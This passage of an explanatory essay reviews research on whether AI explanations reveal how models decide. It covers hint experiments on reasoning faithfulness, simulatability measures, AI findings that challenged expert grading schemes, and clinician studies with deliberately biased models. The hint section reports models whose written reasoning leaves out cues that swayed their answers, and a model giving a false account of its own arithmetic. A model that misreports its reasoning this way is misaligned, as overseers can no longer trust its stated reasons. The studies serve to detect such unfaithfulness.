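A third case was less clear. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain and listed several heart conditions as its reasons. One of these conditions was a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. The model's components for it contributed to the choice, but they received only weak input from any of his symptoms.

### Planting a hint

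Tracing a network's internal steps takes a great deal of work. A simpler experiment is to add a biasing cue to the question and check whether the model's stated reasons mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, attributes this design to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 used cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues swayed the models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning.

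Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. When hints had influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of faithfulness.

Young extended the experiment to 12 models with downloadable weights and 498 multiple-choice questions:

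1. Ask the question without a hint.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Count the hint as influential if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the working acknowledges the hint.

The hints were influential 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint and on how Young classified the working:

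| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

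Both columns describe the same texts. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the other classifier accepted any text containing certain keywords and sent only the rest to the panel. If a model mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds, the keyword search counts that as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 might not.

Results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much such choices matter. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported a rate of 39%, Chua and Evans (2025) reported 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and Young reported 74.8%. Young used more explicit hints and looser criteria, and the model may have changed between studies. Comparisons within one study are safer. Chua and Evans found a rate of 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training, compared with 59% for R1.

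People who use these models often read only the final answer, where the models mentioned hints much less often than in their working. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of hints in the working about 87.5% of the time and in the final answer 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but final answers are usually short, and the prompt did not ask the models to list what influenced them.

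These experiments test for one planted influence, so a model can acknowledge the hint and still misdescribe everything else.

### Do stated reasons help predict what a model will do?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) expect hint experiments to become less informative as models improve and hints stop swaying them, although in Young's experiment hints still swayed each model in 20% to 45% of trials on average. Their paper, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, proposes a measure that doesn't depend on misleading the model. It is based on the idea that if stated reasons reveal how a model decides, they should help a reader predict its decision in a similar case.

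In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second language model, the predictor, then reads about another patient and predicts what the first model will decide. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers compare its accuracy in the two conditions using the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

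If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the NSG is 9/30, or 30%, because the explanation removed 30% of the errors. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean the explanations mislead the predictor.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Most pairs were records that differed in at most two features, such as age or type of chest pain. The study used five predictors, and every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. Average NSG was highest for diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, at 6.0%.

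The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong prediction. This happened in 5% to 15% of cases, most often with the smallest models. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. It spared the women both times, which its stated principle does not explain.

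The misleading explanations did not seem to come mainly from hidden prejudice, however. In income prediction, explanations misled more often if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race. In the breast cancer data, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as likely when the two people differed in radiation therapy. Some errors also came from models answering the same question inconsistently, which no explanation could fix. This inconsistency capped Qwen3-32B's NSG at about 78%, but its measured NSG was only 36%.

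A predictor might benefit from any sensible argument for the answer, whichever model wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the other families it fell by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. The researchers take this drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But most of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model that had seen only the question and the answer, perhaps because different models weigh the same facts in similar ways.

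An explanation can also help predict a model's decisions without correctly describing its computation. Someone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 could correctly predict its answer to any sum it gets right. That account would not raise the NSG score, because a predictor that can add would not need it, but a false account of the steps in a less familiar task could.

### What an expert's approval is worth

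An expert's approval of stated reasons is evidence that they are faithful only if experts approve of faithful reasons more often than unfaithful ones. Suppose half of a model's explanations are faithful, and experts approve of 90% of those and 80% of the rest. The chance that an approved explanation is faithful is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, only slightly above the 50% chance before the experts read it. With addition, approval could even be evidence that the stated reasons are unfaithful. A teacher would give full marks for carrying the 1 and probably fewer for "it's about 92 and ends in 5", which is closer to what the network did.

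An expert's approval of a model's stated reasons is better evidence about whether the answer is right than about how the model reached it, if the expert can check the reasons independently. A lawyer can check an argument against the statute, however the model found it. A radiologist can check a description of an X-ray only by looking at the X-ray. Even a sound argument may not apply to the model's next decision, as GPT-5.2's choice to swerve shows.

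## When was the model right and expert knowledge wrong or incomplete?

Radiologists use a standard five-step scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, to rate how badly arthritis has damaged a knee on an X-ray. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, so earlier research pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

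That conclusion depends on the assumption that the grade captures everything in the knee that causes pain. In 2021 an American team tested this assumption by training a neural network mainly to predict the pain patients reported, on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than the grade a radiologist had given them. A network trained only on grades would have learned to ignore anything the grade leaves out. The team developed the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on another 1,295.

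| Comparison | Gap in pain between Black and other patients | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points | |
| Patients with the same grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Patients with the same predicted pain | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network could also have shrunk the gap through a shortcut, by detecting patients' race and predicting more pain for Black patients. Knee X-rays contain information about much besides arthritis, since the Dartmouth models could predict from them who avoided beer. But the network predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and education group. Adjusting for recruitment site, age, sex, weight, smoking, drinking and several other factors weakened the association between its predictions and pain by less than a fifth.

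The team also trained the network on four of the study's five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, its predictions still accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those for whom the network predicted worse pain were also more likely to be in severe pain at follow-up visits.

These checks make it likely that the grade misses something visible in the knee. When the team removed all Black patients from the training data, the network's advantage over the grade in accounting for the racial gap fell by about half. A scale developed in one population could likewise miss features that matter in another.

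However, nobody knows which image features the network uses. Accounting for 19 features that radiologists already score did not weaken the association between its predictions and pain, and the team could not identify the remaining signal. The predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. More than half of the racial gap in pain also remained, so causes outside the knee may still matter.

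### The tissue around a breast tumour

Pathologists grade breast cancer by scoring how much the cancer cells still form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei look and how many are dividing, a method that goes back to 1928. The grade leaves out the stroma, the supporting tissue around the cancer cells, although earlier studies had found some useful information there.

In *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011) built a system that calculated 6,642 measurements from microscope images instead of starting from the pathologists' list. The system first divided each image into small regions and classified each region as cancer tissue or stroma. After the measurements were calculated, a regression that sets most weights to zero selected those that predicted whether a patient would survive for five years.

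With so many measurements, about 330 would pass a 5% significance test even if none had any real connection with survival. The researchers therefore trained the model on 248 Dutch patients and tested it on 286 patients in Vancouver. By resampling the Dutch data, they found 11 features whose weights were reliably different from zero, and built smaller models from these:

| Features used | *p*-value for the difference in survival between high-risk and low-risk Vancouver patients |
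|---|---|
| Three from the stroma | 0.004 |
| Eight from the cancer tissue | 0.02 |
| All 11 | 0.003 |

The Vancouver patients' survival is good evidence that the stroma contains information the grade omits. Beck and colleagues also call the stromal model the stronger predictor, but two *p*-values this close don't show that either model is better.

One stromal feature had a higher value when the stroma formed large areas separate from the cancer, as it does in a normal breast, and patients with higher values lived longer. Another indicated inflammatory cells in the stroma, which earlier work had already linked to worse outcomes. The third described how spindle-shaped and round nuclei border each other, and its biological meaning was unknown.

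The system was less robust than the main result suggests. The researchers had trained the part that separates cancer tissue from stroma partly on Vancouver images, although they left those patients out of the survival test. When they trained that part on Dutch images alone, the full model no longer divided the Vancouver patients into groups with significantly different survival. Two samples from the same patient also received the same risk class only 69% of the time. If 22% of samples were high-risk, as among the Vancouver patients, two unrelated samples would agree about 66% of the time. A pathologist could reasonably conclude that the stroma deserves study without trusting this system to grade a patient.

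### Forces between dust particles

A dusty plasma is a gas containing free electrons, ions and tiny floating solid particles that pick up electric charge. In *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues tracked between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, moving through argon. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025 as *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*.

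The network that predicted planetary orbits without learning Newton's law of gravitation had to find its own account of motion. Yu and colleagues instead built Newton's second law into their model, so that the neural networks had to learn only the forces. The horizontal acceleration of particle *i* is

$$\vec a_i=\sum_{j\neq i}f_{ij}\,\hat\rho_{ij}+\vec f_i^{\,\mathrm{env}}-\gamma_i\vec v_i$$

The first term adds up the forces from all the other particles, where *f*ᵢⱼ is the force from particle *j* divided by the mass of *i*, and ρ̂ᵢⱼ is its direction. The second is the force from the surroundings, such as the electric field that traps the particles, again divided by mass. The third is drag from the gas, which increases with the particle's velocity **v**ᵢ.

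A separate neural network calculates each force, using only the information that force should depend on. The drag network, for example, receives the particle's average height as a measure of its size, because heavier particles float lower.

The model allows for two particles exerting unequal forces on each other. Ions streaming down past a particle create a positively charged wake beneath it, which can attract a lower particle without an equal pull in return.

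The predicted accelerations had an R² above 0.99 on stretches of the recordings not used in training. But this checks only the sum of the three terms, and an error in one could cancel an error in another. Yu and colleagues therefore calculated each particle's mass in two ways:

- From drag: the drag coefficient depends on gas pressure and the particle's diameter, and the diameter and known density of the plastic give the mass.
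- From the forces between particles: two particles at the same height should push each other equally hard, so if one accelerates 2.6 times as much as the other, it has 1/2.6 of the mass.

The two sets of masses agreed closely in all five experiments. The second method gives only mass ratios, so the researchers set its scale using the manufacturer's figure for the largest particles. The training did not force these ratios to match the ones from drag.

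The model contradicted a common assumption about charge. In the simplest theory, particles at the same height have the same voltage, so their charge is proportional to their diameter. Mass is proportional to the cube of the diameter, which gives

$$q\propto m^{1/3}$$

With the expected exponent of one-third, a particle with eight times the mass should have twice the charge. The measured exponent ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, and at 0.80 the heavier particle has about 5.3 times the charge. The exponent increased with gas pressure, although the five experiments covered only three pressures. Collisions between ions and gas atoms don't appear to explain this increase, because theory predicts that they would push the exponent below one-third.

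The other assumption concerned how quickly the force weakens with distance. For two particles at the same height and a horizontal distance ρ apart, the usual formula is

$$F=\frac{A}{\rho}\left(\frac{1}{\rho}+\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)e^{-\rho/\lambda}$$

where *A* depends on the charges and λ is the screening length. A larger λ means that the force reaches further. Physicists usually treat λ as a property of the plasma, the same for every pair of particles, but in the experiments it was larger for larger particles and varied almost threefold. Yu and colleagues think that the ion wakes are responsible, since the formula treats each particle and its wake as a single charge. An earlier experiment on vibrating particles had also found that λ increased with size.

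To check that their method had not created these results, the researchers simulated 15 particles that obeyed both assumptions. The method recovered an exponent of 0.31 and nearly the same λ for particles of different sizes. It underestimated λ, at about 0.5 millimetres instead of 0.8, so the way λ depends on particle size is more trustworthy than its values. The simulation can rule out only errors that would also arise in its simplified plasma, and measurements from a second laboratory would be stronger evidence.

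### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the program for ideas that strong players lack and could learn.

They began with positions from games in which two late versions of AlphaZero, of different strength, disagreed about the best move. For each position, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers one. The researchers looked for a direction *v* in the network's internal values that separates the preferred continuation from rejected ones:

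$$\min\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's internal values along the preferred and rejected continuations. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v* keeps most entries at or near zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

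Most of the directions found this way were of no use to a chess player, so the researchers applied two filters. First, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept and checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of those remaining. About 17 of every 1,000 concepts would pass both filters.

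Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
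| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four improved, though one did so by only one puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, so they can't establish that its moves were best. The evidence that they were comes from its playing strength and analysis of the positions.

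In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, which justifies a detour that looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever.

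Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a pawn move is an old idea, but suggest that combining it with the queen sacrifice may be new. Not trading a queen for lesser pieces is still good advice in most positions, but AlphaZero's analysis shows an exception that a very strong player had missed.

### How much evidence does it take to overturn an expert belief?

The answer depends on how well supported the belief was to begin with and on how surprising the new evidence would be if the belief were right. Bayes' rule combines the two:

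$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)}{P(\text{right}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}{P(E\mid\text{right})}$$

Here *E* is the new evidence, and "wrong" and "right" refer to the belief. Suppose experts are 95% sure of something, so the odds that they are wrong are 1 to 19. A model's finding passes a test that it would pass three times as often if they were wrong as if they were right. The odds rise to 3 to 19, or a 14% chance that they are wrong. Passing four independent tests of this strength in all would raise the chance to 81%. If the belief had only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, as a basic law of physics might, the same four tests would raise it to only about 1 in 12,000.

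The last factor in the formula is close to 1 for a test that the finding would pass whether or not it was true. Checking the AUC on new patients from the same hospital is often such a test. At hospitals that gave asthma patients extra care, those patients would keep surviving pneumonia more often, even though the doctors were right that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If a model could pass several tests by using the same shortcut, passing them all is little more evidence than passing one. Training the knee network on four sites and testing it on the fifth was more informative, because a shortcut specific to one site would probably have failed.

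Exactly what the experts believed also matters. The breast cancer grade omits the stroma, but that does not mean experts considered the stroma irrelevant, so moderate evidence is enough to justify looking there. The simple theory of charge in a dusty plasma ignores collisions and relies on assumptions about the plasma that may not hold where the particles floated. Its failure is much less surprising than a failure of the laws of electricity would be.

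The link between gangrene of the gallbladder and low blood potassium or sodium doesn't yet meet this standard. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* recommends calling these low levels a "model-associated predictor" rather than a new risk factor "discovered" by AI. The finding comes from a SHAP analysis of a model developed on data from 897 patients at one hospital. SHAP can show that the model relies on these blood levels, but not that low levels contribute to gangrene.

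The model had an AUC of 0.944 on 109 later patients, but they came from the same hospital. The AUC would probably be about the same whether low potassium contributes to gangrene or merely reflects severe illness or treatment. The data also included only patients who had surgery, because doctors confirm gangrene by examining the removed gallbladder. Patients who recovered without an operation could have had unrecognised gangrene, and their blood levels might have been different.

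A second model, tested on patients from several hospitals, doesn't clearly support the link between gangrene and low potassium or sodium. Neither was among its five most important features, which were gallbladder wall thickness, a blood marker of inflammation, fluid around the gallbladder, white blood cell count and trapped stones. This doesn't refute the link, because a useful feature can rank low when others carry the same information. A more informative study would compare equally ill patients at several hospitals, using blood taken before treatment. Low potassium or sodium could still help a surgeon estimate the risk of gangrene, but nobody has shown that correcting it would prevent gangrene.

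### Results that physicists cannot understand

A finding can pass demanding tests and still make no sense to specialists. In *AI's black box problem*, a feature in *Physics World*, Malone (2026) asks what happens if AI produces answers that people can't or don't understand. A later contribution to this debate is *AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?*, an excerpt in *MIT Technology Review* from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. Newsroom America summarises the excerpt in *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026).

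Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will probably soon find solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because physics aims to understand everything from first principles. But he also thinks new tools, perhaps using AI themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

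Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the AlphaZero study, is trying to teach people some of what networks learn. The approach draws on the idea from education that people learn best from problems just beyond what they can solve alone. According to Newsroom America, Huckins doubts that the chess method will work everywhere. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and it is hard to tell how completely the grandmasters understood AlphaZero's ideas. A grandmaster can win with a move they can't fully explain, but scientists would probably be dissatisfied with methods they couldn't explain to colleagues.

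Not knowing what the knee network detects also causes practical problems. Doctors can still test its predictions at a new hospital, but they can't easily foresee which X-ray machines or patients will cause it to fail. They also can't look for the missing sign themselves.

The dusty plasma model avoids some of this difficulty because it treats the force between two particles separately from drag and the effect of the surroundings. Yu and colleagues cannot explain why charge increases so steeply with mass, but they can examine the force between particles on its own. A physicist who proposes a new theory of charging therefore has a specific relationship to explain, between a particle's charge, its mass and the gas pressure.

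## Can experts spot a faulty model from its explanations?

The physicists who examined the dusty plasma model were looking for surprises, but a doctor on a hospital ward has a patient to treat and may only glance at a model's explanation. Regulators have nevertheless hoped that doctors would catch bad models from their explanations. The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it.

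Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians could spot a faulty model from its explanations, in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each reviewed the cases of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had contributed to the patient's condition.

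According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, the clinicians diagnosed two patients without help, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Miliard explains in *JAMA research* that three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from biased ones. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

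The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how researchers deliberately built biased models. One gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained this network to predict age but presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

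Without any model, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. The models changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps helped by 2.2 points with the biased models and 1.5 points with the standard model. The gap should have been much larger if the heat maps had exposed the biased models. The biased predictions did harm mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions patients did not have, and the heat maps did little to prevent this.

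Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought the heat maps were obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the models were behaving incorrectly. Clinicians may have missed this because someone who sees a highlighted collarbone still has to work out that the model is estimating age from bone density and using age to predict pneumonia. They were also asked to diagnose the patient, not to inspect the model, and each saw only three biased predictions. They took part through an online survey and were younger than average for their profession, so doctors at work might do better or worse.

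### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. The researchers planted shortcuts in the training data. For a model that estimated the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays, for example, they put a hospital tag reading "MGH" on every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. They also tried a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

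To check what a model had learned, they added the tag to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how many moved to the tagged class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% moved and sound if fewer than 10% did. They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity, on which unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For the hand X-rays, the results were:

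| Heat maps compared | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

A user who suspects the tag and chooses an image that contains it will therefore see the tag highlighted. But the maps also partly highlighted the tag for models that ignored it, so a user could wrongly conclude that those models relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied on the blurred background.

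The last row concerns a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps will not alert this user. But for three of the four methods, the maps from the faulty and sound models were not very similar, so the maps may contain some sign of the fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some methods may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. A hospital with only one model has no sound copy to compare it with, and no one would know from an unusual map of an untagged hand that a tag was the cause.

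The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
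|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as stripes. Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, heat maps and TCAV still made participants more hesitant about it, but their neutral ratings would not keep a model out of use. The participants were not specialists in the task, so their ratings are only indirect evidence about doctors.

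### What moves doctors' trust

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) varied an explanation's faithfulness to the model separately from its agreement with prior knowledge. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to imagine advising an organisation on whether to recommend various models. In one task, the models distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Participants saw four X-rays, each with an explanation from a different model, and read that every model was 97% accurate.

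The models and explanations were invented. The researchers used a drawing program to highlight either the relevant part of the X-ray or an irrelevant one. They also gave each explanation a faithfulness score, which was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05), and told participants how to interpret it. Participants then chose one of five responses, from rejecting the model (−2) to recommending it (+2). For the 17 doctors who had classified all four X-rays correctly themselves, the average differences in trust were:

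| Change in the explanation | Difference in trust |
|---|---|
| From an irrelevant to a relevant area, when faithful | +1.81 |
| From an irrelevant to a relevant area, when unfaithful | +1.11 |
| From unfaithful to faithful, when the area was relevant | +0.82 |
| From unfaithful to faithful, when the area was irrelevant | +0.11 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant after a correction for the study's 36 tests. (The paper prints the corrected threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is about 0.0014.)

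The first difference is reasonable, because a faithful explanation that highlights an irrelevant area is good evidence against a model. The second is a mistake, because an unfaithful explanation reveals little about the model, whichever area it highlights. The doctors did discount unfaithful explanations, but by less than half.

Expertise in the task seems to matter more than profession. Students who had just learned to tell male monarch butterflies from females also trusted models 1.05 to 1.5 points more when the highlighted area was relevant. Doctors without this lesson showed almost no such preference. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople rely on faithfulness instead, but only one of the four comparisons supporting this was significant, and the students judging X-rays responded to neither relevance nor faithfulness.

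Real heat maps seldom come with a faithfulness score, so a doctor in a hospital has even less to go on besides agreement.

### The two errors of judging by agreement

Experts who judge a model by whether its explanation looks right can accept a faulty model. This can happen if the explanation method traces the lungs in every X-ray, or if the model uses the wrong feature in the right part of the image. Experts can also reject a sound model because its explanation looks strange. The model may be using one feature to cancel noise in another, or it may have found something that specialists have missed.

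Suppose a hospital considers 100 models, of which 10 are faulty. The explanations look wrong to an expert for 6 of the faulty models and 18 of the sound ones. If the expert rejects all 24, they remove more than half of the faulty models, but three-quarters of the models they reject are sound. Four of the 76 models they accept are faulty.

Developers can make the first error more likely by adjusting explanations until experts approve. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, describe a system that recommends insulin doses at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. It explains each dose with an extension of Shapley values that also scores pairs of features. Three specialists reviewed the explanations, and the team turned their objections into constraints. In simplified form, the method chooses the scores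 α that minimise

$$\text{misfit}(\alpha)+\sum_k \lambda_k\,C_k(\alpha)$$

where the misfit is how badly the scores reproduce the model's outputs, *C*ₖ is how far they violate medical rule *k*, and λₖ is the weight of that rule. The specialists named the three most influential features for each dose, and the share of these that appeared in the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. The dosing model itself had not changed. If it responded to blood glucose in the wrong direction, a large enough λₖ would hide this from the doctor.

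The same study tested good recommendations paired with bad explanations. In ten cases, the researchers kept the model's recommended dose but shuffled the scores among the features, without telling the eight participating clinicians. Specialists confirmed that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for clinicians with one to three years of experience. Some may have distrusted a good recommendation, while others may have acted on the false explanation. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how much worse the clinicians' doses became.

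### Experiments in which explanations helped

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested heat maps with practising experts in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. Workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects, and 113 American radiologists inspected 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a model's score, and some also saw a heat map. The heat maps raised accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, from 88.6% to 96.3% in the factory and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists.

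Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s picture quiz. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

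Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that experts got better at catching the model's mistakes. They can also improve by following it more often when it is right:

| Experts | Followed correct advice, without → with explanation | Rejected wrong advice, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Radiologists with heat maps | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
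| Radiologists with GPT-4 | 81.2–90.1% → 90.8–94.0% | 69.4–75.0% → 69.6% |

Only the factory workers became better at rejecting wrong advice. The heat map showed them where the supposed defect was, and they could compare that spot with a picture of a faultless product beside each image. It is much harder to tell by looking whether a faint shadow on an X-ray is a lesion. The clinicians in Jabbour's 2023 experiment had an even harder task, because they would have had to recognise a fault in the model itself.

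Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists were better at identifying GPT-4's errors when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it listed five possible diagnoses. When the list's top suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. But step-by-step reasoning was no better for identifying errors than a diagnosis with little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases instead of 75%, which accounts for some of the benefit.

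*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites the heat map experiments to argue that explanations can help users tell right outputs from wrong ones, even if they can't reliably reveal shortcuts. The factory results support this. The radiologists made better decisions overall but also accepted more of the model's mistakes.

Other studies of clinicians have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which a model's predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it by less than one more percentage point. Six radiologists who used *Proto-Caps*, a lung nodule classifier, did better with its explanations when it was right and tended to do worse when it was wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making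 in medicine* covers 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

### Training, better displays and group-level summaries

Han and colleagues recommend teaching users to interpret explanations and to watch for their own biases. The dog-breed study offers limited support for this, because warning people about shortcuts did not lead those who saw heat maps to reject the faulty model. The warning did help people who used TCAV, but with TCAV someone has to name the suspected concept, and a training course can't list every shortcut a model might learn.

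A better display might make faults easier to recognise, but developers would have to test it on faulty models. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and rules in a study of 39 nurses and physicians. All three increased trust in the model, and attributions increased it most. But in every case, an expert had confirmed that the patient appeared to be at high risk, as the model predicted, so the study can't show whether trust would have fallen when it should.

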